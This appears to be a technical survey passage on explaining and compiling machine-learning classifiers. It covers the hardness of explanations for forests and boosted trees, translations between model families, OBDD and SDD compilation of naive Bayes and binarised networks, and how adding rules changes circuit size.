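Of the nine questions that Audemard and colleagues found tractable for decision trees but NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees and binarised networks, three concern a single decision. They ask for a sufficient reason for it, for the explanations that use the fewest features, and for the changes to the input that would reverse it. The other six concern the classifier as a whole:

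- How many inputs belong to a class?
- Which inputs are they?
- Which features must be present, or absent, in every input of the class?
- Which features make no difference?
- Which features can push the decision in only one direction?
- How close does the class come to a given typical input?

Even decision trees don't make every question easy. Darwiche notes that finding a *shortest* sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree.

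A majority vote among trees is much harder to check than one tree because a forest of small trees can represent any CNF. Each of the CNF's m clauses becomes a small tree that tests the clause's literals one after another and votes 1 as soon as one is true. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0. The forest has 2m − 1 trees, so a majority for 1 requires m votes, which means that all the clauses must be true. The forest can therefore output 1 exactly when the CNF is consistent. For a DNF, the extra trees always vote 1, and a single true term is enough for a majority.

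Computing explanations is also difficult. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani et al., 2025) traces many hardness results to the problem of deciding whether a model gives every input the same class. If a forest refuses every loan application, the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for any refusal. If it grants even one, every sufficient reason for a refusal must contain at least one feature. A fast algorithm for finding sufficient reasons would therefore also determine whether the forest grants any loans.

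In practice, the hardness affects only some models. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees* (2026), computed sufficient reasons directly from boosted trees for 100 inputs in each of 13 datasets, with a limit of 180 seconds per input. Every computation finished on nine of the datasets, but 54 of the 100 did not finish on a dataset about bank customers, nor did 85 on one about contraceptive choices.

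### Which translations stay small?

de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, worked out which families of classifier can be translated into which others without a large increase in size. In a polynomial-time translation, an algorithm builds the new classifier in polynomial time. A polynomial-space translation only requires the second family to be at least as succinct as the first. Every polynomial-time translation is also a polynomial-space one, because a program cannot write a huge output in a short time.

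The families differ mainly in how they combine votes:

- In a random forest, each tree votes +1 or −1, and the class is 1 if the total is at least 0.
- In a boosted tree, each tree also has a weight that multiplies its vote. AdaBoost trains models of this kind.
- In a boosted regression tree, every leaf has its own number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers of the leaves that the input reaches. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost train these.
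- In a Boolean multilayer perceptron, each neuron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and layers of neurons feed into each other.
- A binarised network is a perceptron in which every weight is +1 or −1.

The table lists the main results. "Exponential" means that some classifiers in the first family have only exponentially large equivalents in the second.

| From | To | Size | Reason |
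|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Random forest, CNF or DNF | polynomial | One tree is a forest; each leaf gives a clause or a term |
| CNF or DNF | Decision tree | exponential | A small tree gives both a short CNF and a short DNF, and some formulas have only one of them |
| CNF or DNF | Random forest | polynomial | Constant trees shift the majority |
| Random forest | Decision tree, CNF or DNF | exponential | Majority |
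| Random forest | DNNF | exponential | CNFs without a small DNNF |
| DNNF | Random forest or boosted tree | exponential | Parity |
| Random forest | Boosted tree | polynomial | Set every weight to 1 |
| Boosted tree | Random forest | exponential | Large weights |
| Boosted regression tree | Boosted tree | polynomial | One copy of a tree per leaf value |
| Boosted tree or DNNF | Binarised network | polynomial | Neurons can act as AND gates, OR gates and votes |
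| Binarised network | Boosted tree | exponential | Parity |
| Multilayer perceptron | Binarised network | polynomial | Extra neurons replace the weights |

The results for time and space are the same for all eleven families that de Colnet and Marquis compared. If every classifier in one family has a small equivalent in another, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

This limits fast checks on accurate models. Forests have no small DNNFs in general, so they have no small OBDDs, SDDs or d-DNNFs either. The same holds for boosted trees and neural networks, because forests can be translated into them in polynomial time. Any question that is NP-hard for forests is also NP-hard for every family that allows such a translation.

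### Majority and parity

The majority function separates forests from trees, as the leaf count in the section on size showed.

The expander formulas from the section on size serve the same purpose for DNNFs. The construction with constant votes turns the 1.5n clauses of such a CNF into a forest of 3n − 1 trees, each testing at most two variables.

Parity separates networks from voting trees, partly because a weighted vote of trees cannot compute the parity of n features if every path tests fewer than n of them. Each path then leaves at least one feature untested. Flipping that feature turns an input with an odd number of ones into one with an even number, so each leaf receives equally many inputs of both kinds. The ensemble's scores therefore add up to the same total over the odd inputs as over the even ones. But a correct ensemble would score at least 0 on every odd input and below 0 on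 every even one, so the two totals would differ. For example, no weighted combination of depth-six trees can compute the parity of seven features, however many trees it includes.

This argument shows only that some tree must be deep. To show that the ensemble must also be large, de Colnet and Marquis use Goldmann's 1997 theorem. For large n, a weighted vote over terms needs at least (1/4) × (4/3)^(n/2) terms to compute the parity of n features. Each leaf of a boosted tree corresponds to one term, so the ensemble needs at least as many leaves. For 200 features, the formula gives about 8 × 10^11 leaves.

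An OBDD for the same function has 401 nodes, and a neural network needs only one hidden layer of n neurons. The kth neuron outputs 1 if the input contains at least k ones, and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds these values with alternating signs, which gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

### Regression trees, weights and clones

Boosted regression trees look more expressive than boosted trees, because every leaf can have its own number. De Colnet and Marquis found a quadratic-time translation between them all the same. The loan classifier is small enough to show how it works. Suppose that a bank's ensemble has two regression trees:

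- Tree 1 gives −1 to applicants with a low income. Among the others, it gives +3 to those who have not repaid an earlier loan and −3 to those who have.
- Tree 2 gives +2 to applicants with debts and −2 to those without.

The bank grants the loan if the sum is at least 0. An applicant with a higher income and no repaid loan gets 3 + 2 or 3 − 2, and both are enough. With a repaid loan, the sum is −1 or −5. Applicants with a low income get 1 if they have debts and −3 if they don't. These decisions are the same as those of the familiar loan classifier f.

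The translation first makes one copy of Tree 1 for each value at its leaves. The copy for a value w has +1 at the leaves where the original had w and −1 at all other leaves. Call the copies for 3, −3 and −1 A, B and C. The expression (w/2) × (copy + 1) is then equal to w at the right leaves and 0 everywhere else, so

Tree 1 = (3/2)(A + 1) − (3/2)(B + 1) − (1/2)(C + 1).

Tree 2 is simply 2D, where D votes +1 for applicants with debts and −1 for the rest. Doubling everything removes the fractions, and the condition for a loan becomes

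3A − 3B − C + 4D − 1 ≥ 0.

This is a boosted tree with five weighted members, one of them constant. For applicant 101 (low income, no repaid loan, debts), A and B are −1, and C and D are +1. The total is −3 + 3 − 1 + 4 − 1 = 2, twice the original sum of 1.

The size grows because each regression tree is copied once for each distinct leaf value. A tree with 64 leaves has 127 nodes, so if all its leaf values differ, its 64 copies have 8,128 nodes in total. This increase is moderate, and the copying lets algorithms written for boosted trees also work on the output of XGBoost.

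One more step produces a random forest. A tree with weight 3 becomes three identical trees, and a negative weight also swaps the signs at the leaves. The loan ensemble becomes 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 12 trees with equal votes. But a weight of a million, which takes only 20 bits to store, requires a million copies.

Cloning is wasteful, but no method can always avoid the growth in size. De Colnet and Marquis take a function from Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov that adds up products of two features, with weights that are powers of two up to 2^n. A boosted tree can compute it with about 4n² trees of three tests each, but any random forest that computes it has a size at least proportional to 2^(n/2)/n^(5/2). For n = 100, the boosted tree uses about 40,000 small trees, while the random forest needs roughly 10^10 nodes, ignoring a constant factor. This result requires weights that can be arbitrarily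 long. If a program stores every weight in a fixed number of bits, cloning increases the size by at most a constant factor, though that factor may be far too large in practice.

Networks can remove large weights with less growth in size because they can do arithmetic in additional layers. The translation replaces a connection of weight 6, for example, with two parallel connections of weights 2 and 4. Once all of a neuron's weights are powers of two, an OBDD of polynomial size over these connections can represent the neuron, and each node of the OBDD becomes three neurons with small weights. Relay neurons then reduce the small weights to +1 and −1. De Colnet and Marquis warn that this method can make the network much deeper and may be impractical.

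The small OBDD in this construction doesn't make the neuron easy to check, because it uses a separate variable for each parallel connection although these connections all carry the same signal. When the diagram is written in terms of the original inputs, it tests the same variable several times on one path, and the simple consistency check fails for such diagrams.

### Bayesian network classifiers

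Worst-case bounds don't determine how large the compiled form of a particular trained model will be. Researchers have studied these sizes longest for Bayesian networks. The simplest kind, a naive Bayes classifier, treats the features as independent once the class is known. The pregnancy classifier introduced at the beginning is an example, with a starting probability of 0.87 and a threshold of 0.90.

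Chan and Darwiche published a compiler for these classifiers in 2003. It builds a decision tree over the features but merges nodes whenever the rest of the classifier would behave identically. For example, the probability of pregnancy is 0.948 after a positive urine test and a negative blood test, and 0.924 with the two results reversed. For each possible scan result, the final decision is the same in both cases, so one node can handle both. Darwiche uses the term *equivalence interval* for a range of starting probabilities that all lead to the same decisions. For the full classifier, it runs from 0.684 to 0.970.

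Merging limits the size of the diagram. After i yes/no features, the next level has at most 2^i nodes because there are only 2^i combinations of values. If m features remain, that level also has at most 2^m + 1 nodes. Earlier results affect the rest of the decision only through the current probability, so two nodes can be merged if the same combinations of the remaining features reach the threshold from both. When the 2^m combinations are ranked by how strongly they favour "yes", the ones that reach the threshold are always the top k, and k can only range from 0 to 2^m. The diagram is therefore widest in the middle, and its size for n features is at most proportional to 2^(n/2), or b^(n/2) if each feature has up to b values.

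*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, which have a tree of hidden variables between the class and the features, so groups of features can depend on each other. The compiler works through one group at a time, and effective merging is guaranteed only at the end of a group. It picks the smaller groups first, so the next group contains at most half of the remaining features. In the worst case, it reads n/2 features and then has to expand another n/4 before it can merge, which gives a bound proportional to b^(3n/4). With 40 yes/no features, this is about a billion, compared with about a million for naive Bayes and a trillion for a complete table.

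Shih and colleagues also proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into an OBDD is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the number partitioning problem, which asks whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number *n* becomes a feature that adds *n* to the evidence for class 1 if present and subtracts *n* if absent. The classifier outputs 1 when the total is above 0.

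For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the eight inputs have totals of 6, 4, 2, 0, 0, −2, −4 and −6, so three of them belong to class 1. For 4, 2 and 1, the totals are 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, so four belong to class 1. Reversing all the features reverses the sign of the total, so exactly half of the inputs are in class 1 unless some total is 0, which means that the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, as in 3 = 2 + 1. An OBDD allows fast counting of the inputs in class 1, so a fast compiler to OBDDs would solve the partitioning problem quickly.

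Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. It was right 91.0% of the time, and its OBDD had 630 nodes. That is far fewer than the 65,536 possible voting records, but it is not far from the worst case, because merging alone limits an OBDD over 16 features to 757 test nodes. A similar classifier with 60 features might well need hundreds of millions of nodes.

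The OBDD let the researchers examine every decision the classifier could make. These decisions have 506 sufficient reasons in total, each containing 9 to 13 votes, so no set of eight votes is enough to settle the prediction.

### Neural networks with yes/no signals

A neuron with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output makes the same kind of decision as a naive Bayes classifier, since it adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

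1.15 A + 0.95 B − 1.05 C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold. If C is 1, the neuron needs both. It therefore computes (¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B), and so does the simpler neuron A + B − C ≥ 1.

Compilation is much easier when the weights are whole numbers. As with the weighted sums in the previous section, the number of states is limited, so the OBDD's size is at most proportional to nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This is consistent with the hardness proof because the hard cases of number partitioning involve numbers with many digits, which make W extremely large.

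Any neuron with decimal weights can be converted to this form by multiplying the weights by a power of ten and dropping the remaining decimals, though this may change some decisions. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on single neurons that distinguish handwritten digits in 16 × 16-pixel black-and-white images. When distinguishing 0 from 1, a neuron was still about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% accurate with two. The OBDD grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory.

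The bound nW explains this growth. With 256 weights of at most 99, it is about 6.5 million, and with weights of at most 99,999, it is about 6.5 billion. The last few digits therefore greatly increase the size but add little accuracy. However, properties proved for the rounded neuron need not hold for the original, so a bank that compiles the rounded neuron should also use it to make decisions.

Compiling a whole network takes three steps:

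1. Compile each neuron into an OBDD.
2. Connect the resulting circuits in the same way as the neurons. This gives a Boolean circuit for the network, but usually not a decomposable one, because different neurons read the same inputs.
3. Compile this circuit into an SDD with a bottom-up compiler.

Each operation in the third step takes polynomial time, but a long series of them can still produce an exponentially large SDD.

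Shi and colleagues tried the method on networks that tell two digits apart. A 3 × 3 filter moves across the image and produces a 7 × 7 grid, a 2 × 2 filter reduces this to a 3 × 3 grid, and a final neuron takes the nine results as input. They compiled these networks exactly, without rounding the weights.

| Network | Test accuracy | SDD nodes | SDD edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
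| 1 or 2, first training run | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 or 2, second training run | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

These SDDs are very small for functions of 256 pixels, which have 2^256 possible images. However, the networks are unusually easy to compile because no neuron has more than nine inputs and neighbouring filters share only a few pixels. The results provide little evidence about networks in which every neuron takes the whole image as input.

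The last two networks have the same architecture and differ only in the random numbers used in training, yet one's SDD has eight times as many edges as the other's. A network's architecture is therefore a poor predictor of its compiled size.

The SDDs also show that the two networks differ in how stable their decisions are, which their accuracies don't reflect. To measure stability, a program conjoins f | x and f | ¬x for every pixel x, leaving the images that stay in class 1 whichever single pixel changes. Repeating the step finds the images that survive two changes, then three, and the program counts the models each time. Averaged over all possible images, it takes 11.77 pixel changes to reverse a decision of the first network and 3.62 for the second. On the test images, the averages are closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

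Shi and colleagues found an image for which three white pixels are a sufficient reason for the network that distinguishes 0 from 1 to answer "0". When they kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, the network still answered "0". The network had learned which pixels separate the training images, and the compiled form showed that as few as three can determine its answer.

### Turning a forest into one tree

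A random forest is easy to write as a circuit. The standard method, which Darwiche describes, converts each tree into a circuit and combines the results with a majority circuit. But the trees share features, so the combined circuit is not guaranteed to be tractable.

A program can also merge the trees directly by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path then passes through all the trees, and its final leaf gets the class with the most votes. Ten trees with eight leaves each produce 8^10 leaves, about a billion, before the program removes impossible and unnecessary branches.

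Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, looked for the smallest decision tree that agrees with a forest on every input. They proved that finding this tree is NP-hard, and so is even checking whether a given tree agrees with a forest. The smallest tree's depth is at most the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, as in the construction above. Some specially designed forests need this depth, but the trees in the paper's experiments were generally shallower.

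Their algorithm works on regions of the input space. As in the medical tree from the beginning, thresholds divide every feature into intervals, and a combination of one interval per feature, called a *cell*, has a single class. A *region* is a box made up of neighbouring cells. The algorithm finds the smallest possible depth for each region as follows:

- If all cells in the region have the same class, the depth is 0.
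- Otherwise, try every threshold that divides the region in two. The depth is 1 plus the larger depth of the two parts, for the threshold that makes this number smallest.

In the twelve-tree loan forest, each of the three features has a single threshold, so there are 2^3 = 8 cells and 3^3 = 27 regions. Splitting first on x1 gives two parts that each need one more test, so the depth is 2. Splitting first on x2 or x3 gives a part that needs two more tests, so the depth is 3. The algorithm therefore starts with x1 and recovers the loan tree, which has three tests and four leaves.

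The number of regions grows quickly. Five features with nine thresholds each give 100,000 cells and about 503 million regions. Vidal and colleagues avoid many of them by skipping thresholds that can't reduce the tree's depth. If the left part of a split already needs at least as deep a tree as the right part, moving the threshold further right only enlarges the left part, so the algorithm can skip all those thresholds. With such shortcuts, it found provably smallest trees for many of their datasets, and Vidal and colleagues describe the results as typically simpler than the forests.

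The 2026 experiments by Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues give a less encouraging picture. They ran a heuristic version of the algorithm, which still produces an equivalent tree but not necessarily the smallest one. The forests had only ten trees of limited depth, and each run had four hours. Two of the 13 datasets finished:

| Dataset | Records | Nodes in the tree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
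| contraceptive | 1,473 | 281,752 | 174 seconds |
| compas | 6,172 | 7,806,968 | 2,248 seconds |

The researchers tried more or deeper trees to improve the forests' predictions, but no run finished within four hours. The heuristic doesn't minimise size, so there may be equivalent trees smaller than these two. Still, the forests they came from were far smaller than those engineers commonly use.

The tree for compas has over a thousand nodes for every record in the dataset. About half of the nodes, nearly four million, are leaves. Each record reaches only one leaf, so more than 99.8% of the leaves contain no record. Most of the tree reproduces how the forest would classify inputs that never occurred in the data, because an exact translation has to match the forest on those inputs too. The same researchers therefore prefer to correct a small tree step by step, and only for inputs that actually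 occur.

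## How much can a compiled model grow when a constraint is added?

A bank can add two kinds of constraint to a compiled classifier. The first is a rule about decisions, such as "no loan without a repaid earlier loan". This rule changes the function, and the new function may need a larger or smaller circuit than the old one. The second is a requirement on the circuit's shape, such as testing the variables in a certain order because another program requires it. The function stays the same, but every circuit of the required shape may be far larger than the current one.

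### Adding a rule to a tree or an OBDD

If a rule only forbids loans, the new classifier is f ∧ R, where R is true for the applicants who may have a loan under the rule. (Some rules also demand loans. They call for rectification, the subject of the next section.)

To conjoin two decision trees, a program replaces every 1-leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second. The 0-leaves stay, because the conjunction is 0 whenever the first tree outputs 0. If the first tree has p leaves of class 1 and q of class 0, and the second has r and s respectively, the result has pr leaves of class 1 and q + ps of class 0. Two trees with 50 leaves of each class can give a tree with 2,500 + 2,550 = 5,050 leaves. This is an upper limit, since the program can then remove every test whose answer is already fixed by earlier tests on the same path.

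The loan tree has two leaves of each class, and the rule about repaid loans has a tree with a single test of x2. On the path where x1 and x2 are both 0, the rule's test of x2 repeats the earlier one and leads to a refusal, so everyone without a low income is now refused. On the path where x1 and x3 are both 1, x2 has not been tested yet, so its test stays. After the clean-up, the tree tests x1, x3 and x2 in turn and grants the loan only when all three are 1. It has three tests and four leaves, the same as before.

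In an OBDD, several paths can share a node, and copying the second diagram under each path would lose this sharing. If both diagrams use the same variable order, a program can walk through them in parallel. It starts with the pair of root nodes, tests whichever of their variables comes first in the order, and moves to a child node in each diagram whose current node tests that variable. A pair that contains a 0-leaf becomes a 0-leaf, and a pair of 1-leaves becomes a 1-leaf. The program stores the result for each pair and reuses it, so each pair adds at most one node, and diagrams with a and b nodes give a result with at most ab nodes.

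The result is often much smaller than the product of the two sizes. For example, over 100 variables, the OBDDs for "the number of ones is divisible by 3" and "the number of ones is divisible by 4" have just under 300 and just under 400 test nodes, so the product is close to 120,000. But the program only pairs nodes on the same level, where the first OBDD has at most three nodes and the second at most four. This gives at most twelve pairs per level, so the result has fewer than 1,200 test nodes. Most levels need all twelve, because the result has to track the remainder after dividing the number of ones by 12.

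Darwiche and Marquis also describe conjoining two BDDs by redirecting the 1-leaf of the first to the root of the second, which gives a much smaller diagram, of size a + b. However, a path through both diagrams may then test the same variable twice, and the fast consistency check no longer works. Keeping the check requires the larger construction, whose size can reach a × b.

### Twenty small rules and a million leaves

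A bank rarely adds only one rule, and the size can multiply with each one. Suppose applicants must prove m things, such as identity and address, and the bank accepts either of two documents for each. Let x_i be 1 if the applicant has supplied the first document for item i, and y_i be 1 if the applicant has supplied the second. The bank starts with a one-leaf tree that approves every applicant, then adds the rule x_i ∨ y_i for i = 1, 2, ..., m.

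The tree for each rule has three leaves. It tests x_i and accepts if x_i is 1. Otherwise it tests y_i, accepting if y_i is 1 and refusing if it is 0. Two of the three leaves have class 1, so each added rule doubles the number of class-1 leaves. The rules share no variables, so the clean-up finds nothing to remove. After m rules, the combined tree has 2^m class-1 leaves and 2^m − 1 class-0 leaves. For 20 rules, that is 1,048,576 and 1,048,575.

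No method of building the tree can avoid this, as a leaf count like the one for majority shows. There are 2^m inputs in which exactly one variable of each pair is 1, and all belong to class 1. If two different ones, a and b, reached the same leaf, they would differ in some pair i, say with x_i = 1 and y_i = 0 in a, and the reverse in b. Both inputs follow the same path but disagree on x_i and y_i, so the path tests neither variable. If we change x_i to 0 in a, the new input therefore still reaches the leaf and is assigned to class 1, but it breaks the rule because x_i and y_i are both 0. Each of the 2^m inputs therefore needs its own leaf, whatever the order of tests or rules.

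An OBDD that tests variables in the order x1, y1, x2, y2 and so on needs only 2m test nodes. After each pair, all paths that have satisfied the rule meet at a single node, so each new rule adds two nodes at the end.

| Form of the m rules | Size | Size for m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CNF | m clauses | 20 |
| OBDD, each x_i next to its y_i | 2m test nodes | 40 |
| d-DNNF | 5m connections | 100 |
| Decision tree | 2^m leaves of class 1 | 1,048,576 |
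| DNF | 2^m terms | 1,048,576 |
| OBDD, all x variables first | 2^(m+1) − 2 test nodes | 2,097,150 |
| List of all models | 3^m models | 3,486,784,401 |

The OBDD with all the x variables first is large for the same reason as in the earlier variable-order example. Darwiche and Marquis use the formula for the document rules to show that a list of models can grow exponentially under conjunction, even though each rule alone has only three models.

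Further rules can also shrink the tree. If the bank stops accepting the first document for every item, all x_i must be 0 and all y_i must be 1. Only one input remains, so a tree with 41 leaves is enough. A program can avoid building an intermediate tree with two million leaves by adding this rule at the start instead of the end.

Darwiche and Marquis show that conjoining two circuits takes polynomial time in several forms, but conjoining an arbitrary number of them does not in any of the forms they accept as targets for compilation (for some forms, this result assumes P ≠ NP). A single clause is easy to write in nearly all of these forms, so a fast way to conjoin any number of circuits would also compile every CNF formula quickly.

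For some sets of rules, though, the growth from each step is guaranteed not to compound. Capelli and colleagues add clauses one at a time to a TDD and shrink it to its smallest form after each step. With m clauses and n variables, this takes time mn multiplied by a polynomial in k, where k is the greatest width the TDD reaches along the way. For a CNF of treewidth t, they construct a vtree on which *every* subset of the clauses has width at most 2^t, so the clauses can be added in any order without producing a large intermediate diagram. The document rules have treewidth 1, so their TDD never needs more than two nodes at any vtree node. Berkholz and Micun report that TiDiDi, a program that compiles into TDDs, did quite well for a bottom-up solver at the 2026 Model Counting Competition.

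### Why two DNNFs are hard to conjoin

The OBDD method depends on a common variable order. Without one, conjunction can be as hard as SAT, and a simple construction shows why. Take any CNF, such as the one for the loan classifier:

(¬x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x1 ∨ ¬x2)

Each occurrence of a variable gets its own name. Here x1 occurs twice, so it becomes a in one clause and b in the other, and the formula turns into (¬a ∨ x3) ∧ (b ∨ ¬x2). Each variable now occurs only once, so an OBDD that reads the formula clause by clause needs one test node per literal. A second small OBDD checks that all copies of each variable agree, in this case that a = b. It reads the copies of each variable consecutively, so its variable order usually differs from that of the first OBDD.

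An assignment satisfies both OBDDs exactly when it corresponds to a model of the original CNF. A program that could conjoin the two in polynomial time, into a form that allows a fast consistency check, would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time. Darwiche and Marquis conclude that, unless P = NP, OBDDs with different variable orders cannot be conjoined in polynomial time, and neither can the more general FBDDs, d-DNNFs and DNNFs.

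Sometimes the compiled result must be large, however much computing time is available. For example, the horizontal clauses of the grid from the section on size have a small OBDD, and so do the vertical clauses, but the conjunction of the two sets has no small DNNF.

Both examples conjoin two large circuits that share most of their variables. Adding a rule about a few features is much less of a problem, even for a d-DNNF without a vtree. A formula from Darwiche and Marquis covers this case. For each setting γ of the rule's features that satisfies the rule, the program fixes those features in f and builds γ ∧ (f | γ). It then joins the results with an OR gate. The AND gates are decomposable because f | γ no longer contains the features in γ, and the OR gate is deterministic because no input matches more than one setting.

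A rule about k features has at most 2^k settings, so the circuit grows by a factor of at most about 2^k. For a clause, k branches are enough. The rule x ∨ y, for example, gives

(x ∧ (f | x)) ∨ (¬x ∧ y ∧ (f | ¬x ∧ y)),

which is roughly twice the size of f at most. A clause with three literals at most triples the circuit, give or take a few connections. But ten such clauses, added one by one, can still multiply it by 3^10 = 59,049 if the copies do not simplify.

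### What a shared vtree changes

The step that goes wrong in a general DNNF is the conjunction of two AND gates. Suppose that one gate separates A and B from C and D, while the other separates A and C from B and D. The program cannot match the inputs of one gate with those of the other, because every possible match leaves shared variables on both sides. If both circuits follow the same vtree, the gates always line up. The algorithm of Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche uses this to conjoin two circuits α and β:

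1. If one of them is the constant 0, return 0. If one is the constant 1, return the other.
2. If α and β belong to separate parts of the vtree, they share no variables, so join them with an AND gate.
3. If both are literals of the same variable, return that literal if they are equal and 0 if they are not.
4. If α is an OR gate, conjoin each of its inputs with β and join the results with an OR gate. Do the same with the roles reversed if only β is an OR gate.
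5. If both are AND gates, take the higher of their two vtree nodes. Conjoin the parts that belong to its left side, conjoin the parts that belong to its right side, and join the two results with an AND gate.

If the program stores earlier results, it processes each pair of gates only once, which gives the product bound mentioned earlier. The circuit stays deterministic because the inputs of the OR gate in step 4 were already mutually exclusive, and they remain so when each is conjoined with β.

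The parity circuit, (P1 ∧ Q0) ∨ (P0 ∧ Q1), has A and B on the left side of its vtree and C and D on the right. Suppose we add the rule A = C, written as (A ∧ C) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬C). The circuit and the rule have two branches each, so there are four pairs to conjoin. For the pair P1 ∧ Q0 and A ∧ C, the program conjoins P1 with A to get A ∧ ¬B, and Q0 with C to get C ∧ D. The result has one model, 1011. The other pairs contribute 0100, 1110 and 0001, so four of the circuit's eight models obey the rule.

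A clause contains only an OR gate, so it follows every vtree and bottom-up compilation can start from it. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche point out that some applications in formal verification need a bottom-up compiler, because engineers compile the parts of a system separately and then combine them.

### The cost of keeping SDDs canonical

An SDD joins primes with subs in the form (p1 ∧ s1) ∨ ... ∨ (pk ∧ sk). If s1 and s2 are the same sub s, a program can merge their primes and write (p1 ∨ p2) ∧ s. An SDD is *compressed* when no such merges remain, and after some routine trimming it is the canonical SDD for its vtree. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2015), in *On the Role of Canonicity in Knowledge Compilation*, proved that merging can make an SDD exponentially larger, even though each merge replaces two terms with one.

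The example has m switches Y1, ..., Ym and m values X1, ..., Xm. The function finds the first switch that is on and outputs the value with the same number. If every switch is off, it outputs 0. Another variable, Z, has no effect on the output. The vtree separates Z from the other variables at the root, and the X variables from the Y variables one level below.

Without compression, the SDD has 2m + 1 primes at the top. For each i, two primes cover the case where Y_i is the first switch on, one with X_i = 1 and the other with X_i = 0. The last prime covers the case where all the switches are off. Each prime is a short term, and the whole SDD has size proportional to m².

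The only subs are the constants 1 and 0, so compression merges all the primes with sub 1 into a single prime. This prime is the original function again, and under the vtree it must now be split between the X and the Y variables. Each of the 2^m settings of the X variables leaves a different function of the switches, so the compressed node needs 2^m primes. With m = 20, compression reduces the 41 primes at the top to two, but one of these contains a node with over a million primes.

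Conjoining or disjoining two canonical SDDs can cause exponential growth. So can forgetting a variable or even fixing one, although in nearly every other form, fixing a variable doesn't cause this growth. In a canonical SDD, fixing a variable can make two different subs equal, and the program then has to merge their primes.

In Van den Broeck and Darwiche's experiments, compiling a model clause by clause was much more feasible with compressed SDDs, although the polynomial bound for uncompressed SDDs would suggest the opposite. A likely reason is that the bound covers a single step, while a compiler takes hundreds, and unmerged duplicates can multiply from one step to the next.

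### Negation and exceptions

Some rules add exceptions instead of prohibitions, such as "also grant the loan to anyone for whom g is true". The new classifier is f ∨ g. In a DNNF this takes one extra OR gate, but the gate may not be deterministic, and then the bank can no longer count the approved applicants. Writing the classifier as f ∨ (¬f ∧ g) keeps the gate deterministic but requires the negation of f.

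Decision trees, OBDDs and SDDs are easy to negate. For a d-DNNF, the difficulty is the OR gates. Negating an AND gate a ∧ b gives ¬a ∨ (a ∧ ¬b), which is deterministic, and decomposable because a and b share no variables. Negating an OR gate a ∨ b gives ¬a ∧ ¬b, which is usually not decomposable because a and b usually share variables. Darwiche and Marquis asked in 2002 whether d-DNNFs can be negated in polynomial time, and the question was still open in 2024.

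For structured d-DNNFs the answer is no. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* constructs functions with a structured d-DNNF of size N for which every structured DNNF of the negation has size about N^(log N), leaving out smaller factors in the exponent. The proof has three parts:

- It starts from a known DNF with k literals per term and about 2^k terms, no two of which can be true together. For one particular division of the variables into two groups, covering the inputs on which the DNF is false takes about 2^(k²) rectangles. With k = 20 and smaller factors ignored, this means a million terms against 10^120 rectangles.
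- A vtree could avoid that division of the variables. The proof therefore replaces each variable with an OR of many copies and adds switches that select one of many ways to permute the copies. However a vtree divides the variables, some permutation puts a copy of every original variable on the side where the argument needs it.
- The new function still has a DNF whose terms exclude each other, and a term can follow any vtree. An OR gate over the terms is thus a fairly small structured d-DNNF, while the negation inherits the large number of rectangles.

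The result leaves open whether the growth could be fully exponential for other functions. The same paper proves a similar bound for disjunction, even if both circuits follow the same vtree, and for *forgetting* a variable x, which means replacing f by (f | x) ∨ (f | ¬x). The new function is true if some value of x makes f true. Forgetting is at least as hard as disjunction here, because forgetting x in (x ∧ f) ∨ (¬x ∧ g) gives f ∨ g.

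In the table, "yes" means a program can do the operation in polynomial time. "No" means some results need more than polynomial size, whichever program produces them. Two circuits in the same row follow the same variable order or vtree unless noted otherwise.

| Form | Conjoin two | Disjoin two | Negate | Forget one variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OBDD, TDD, SDD | yes | yes | yes | yes |
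| Compressed SDD | no | no | yes | no |
| Structured d-DNNF | yes | no | no | no |
| Structured DNNF | yes | yes | no | yes |
| OBDDs with different orders | no | no | yes | yes |
| FBDD | no | no | yes | no |
| d-DNNF | no | no | open | no |
| DNNF | no | yes | no | yes |

### Making a circuit smooth

Smoothness, the mildest of the common requirements on a circuit's shape, means that all inputs of an OR gate contain the same variables. It simplifies model counting but isn't required for the consistency check.

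The increase in size depends on how much the added gates share. Take the rule "at least one of x1, ..., x100 is 1", written as the d-DNNF x1 ∨ (¬x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ ...))). The branch x1 lacks the 99 variables after it, the branch x2 lacks the 98 after it, and so on. If the program attaches a separate x ∨ ¬x for each missing variable, it adds 4,950 of them. It can instead build one chain, in which the part for x_i is the conjunction of x_i ∨ ¬x_i and the part for x_(i+1). Each branch with missing variables then connects to the chain at its first missing variable, and 99 copies of x ∨ ¬x are enough.

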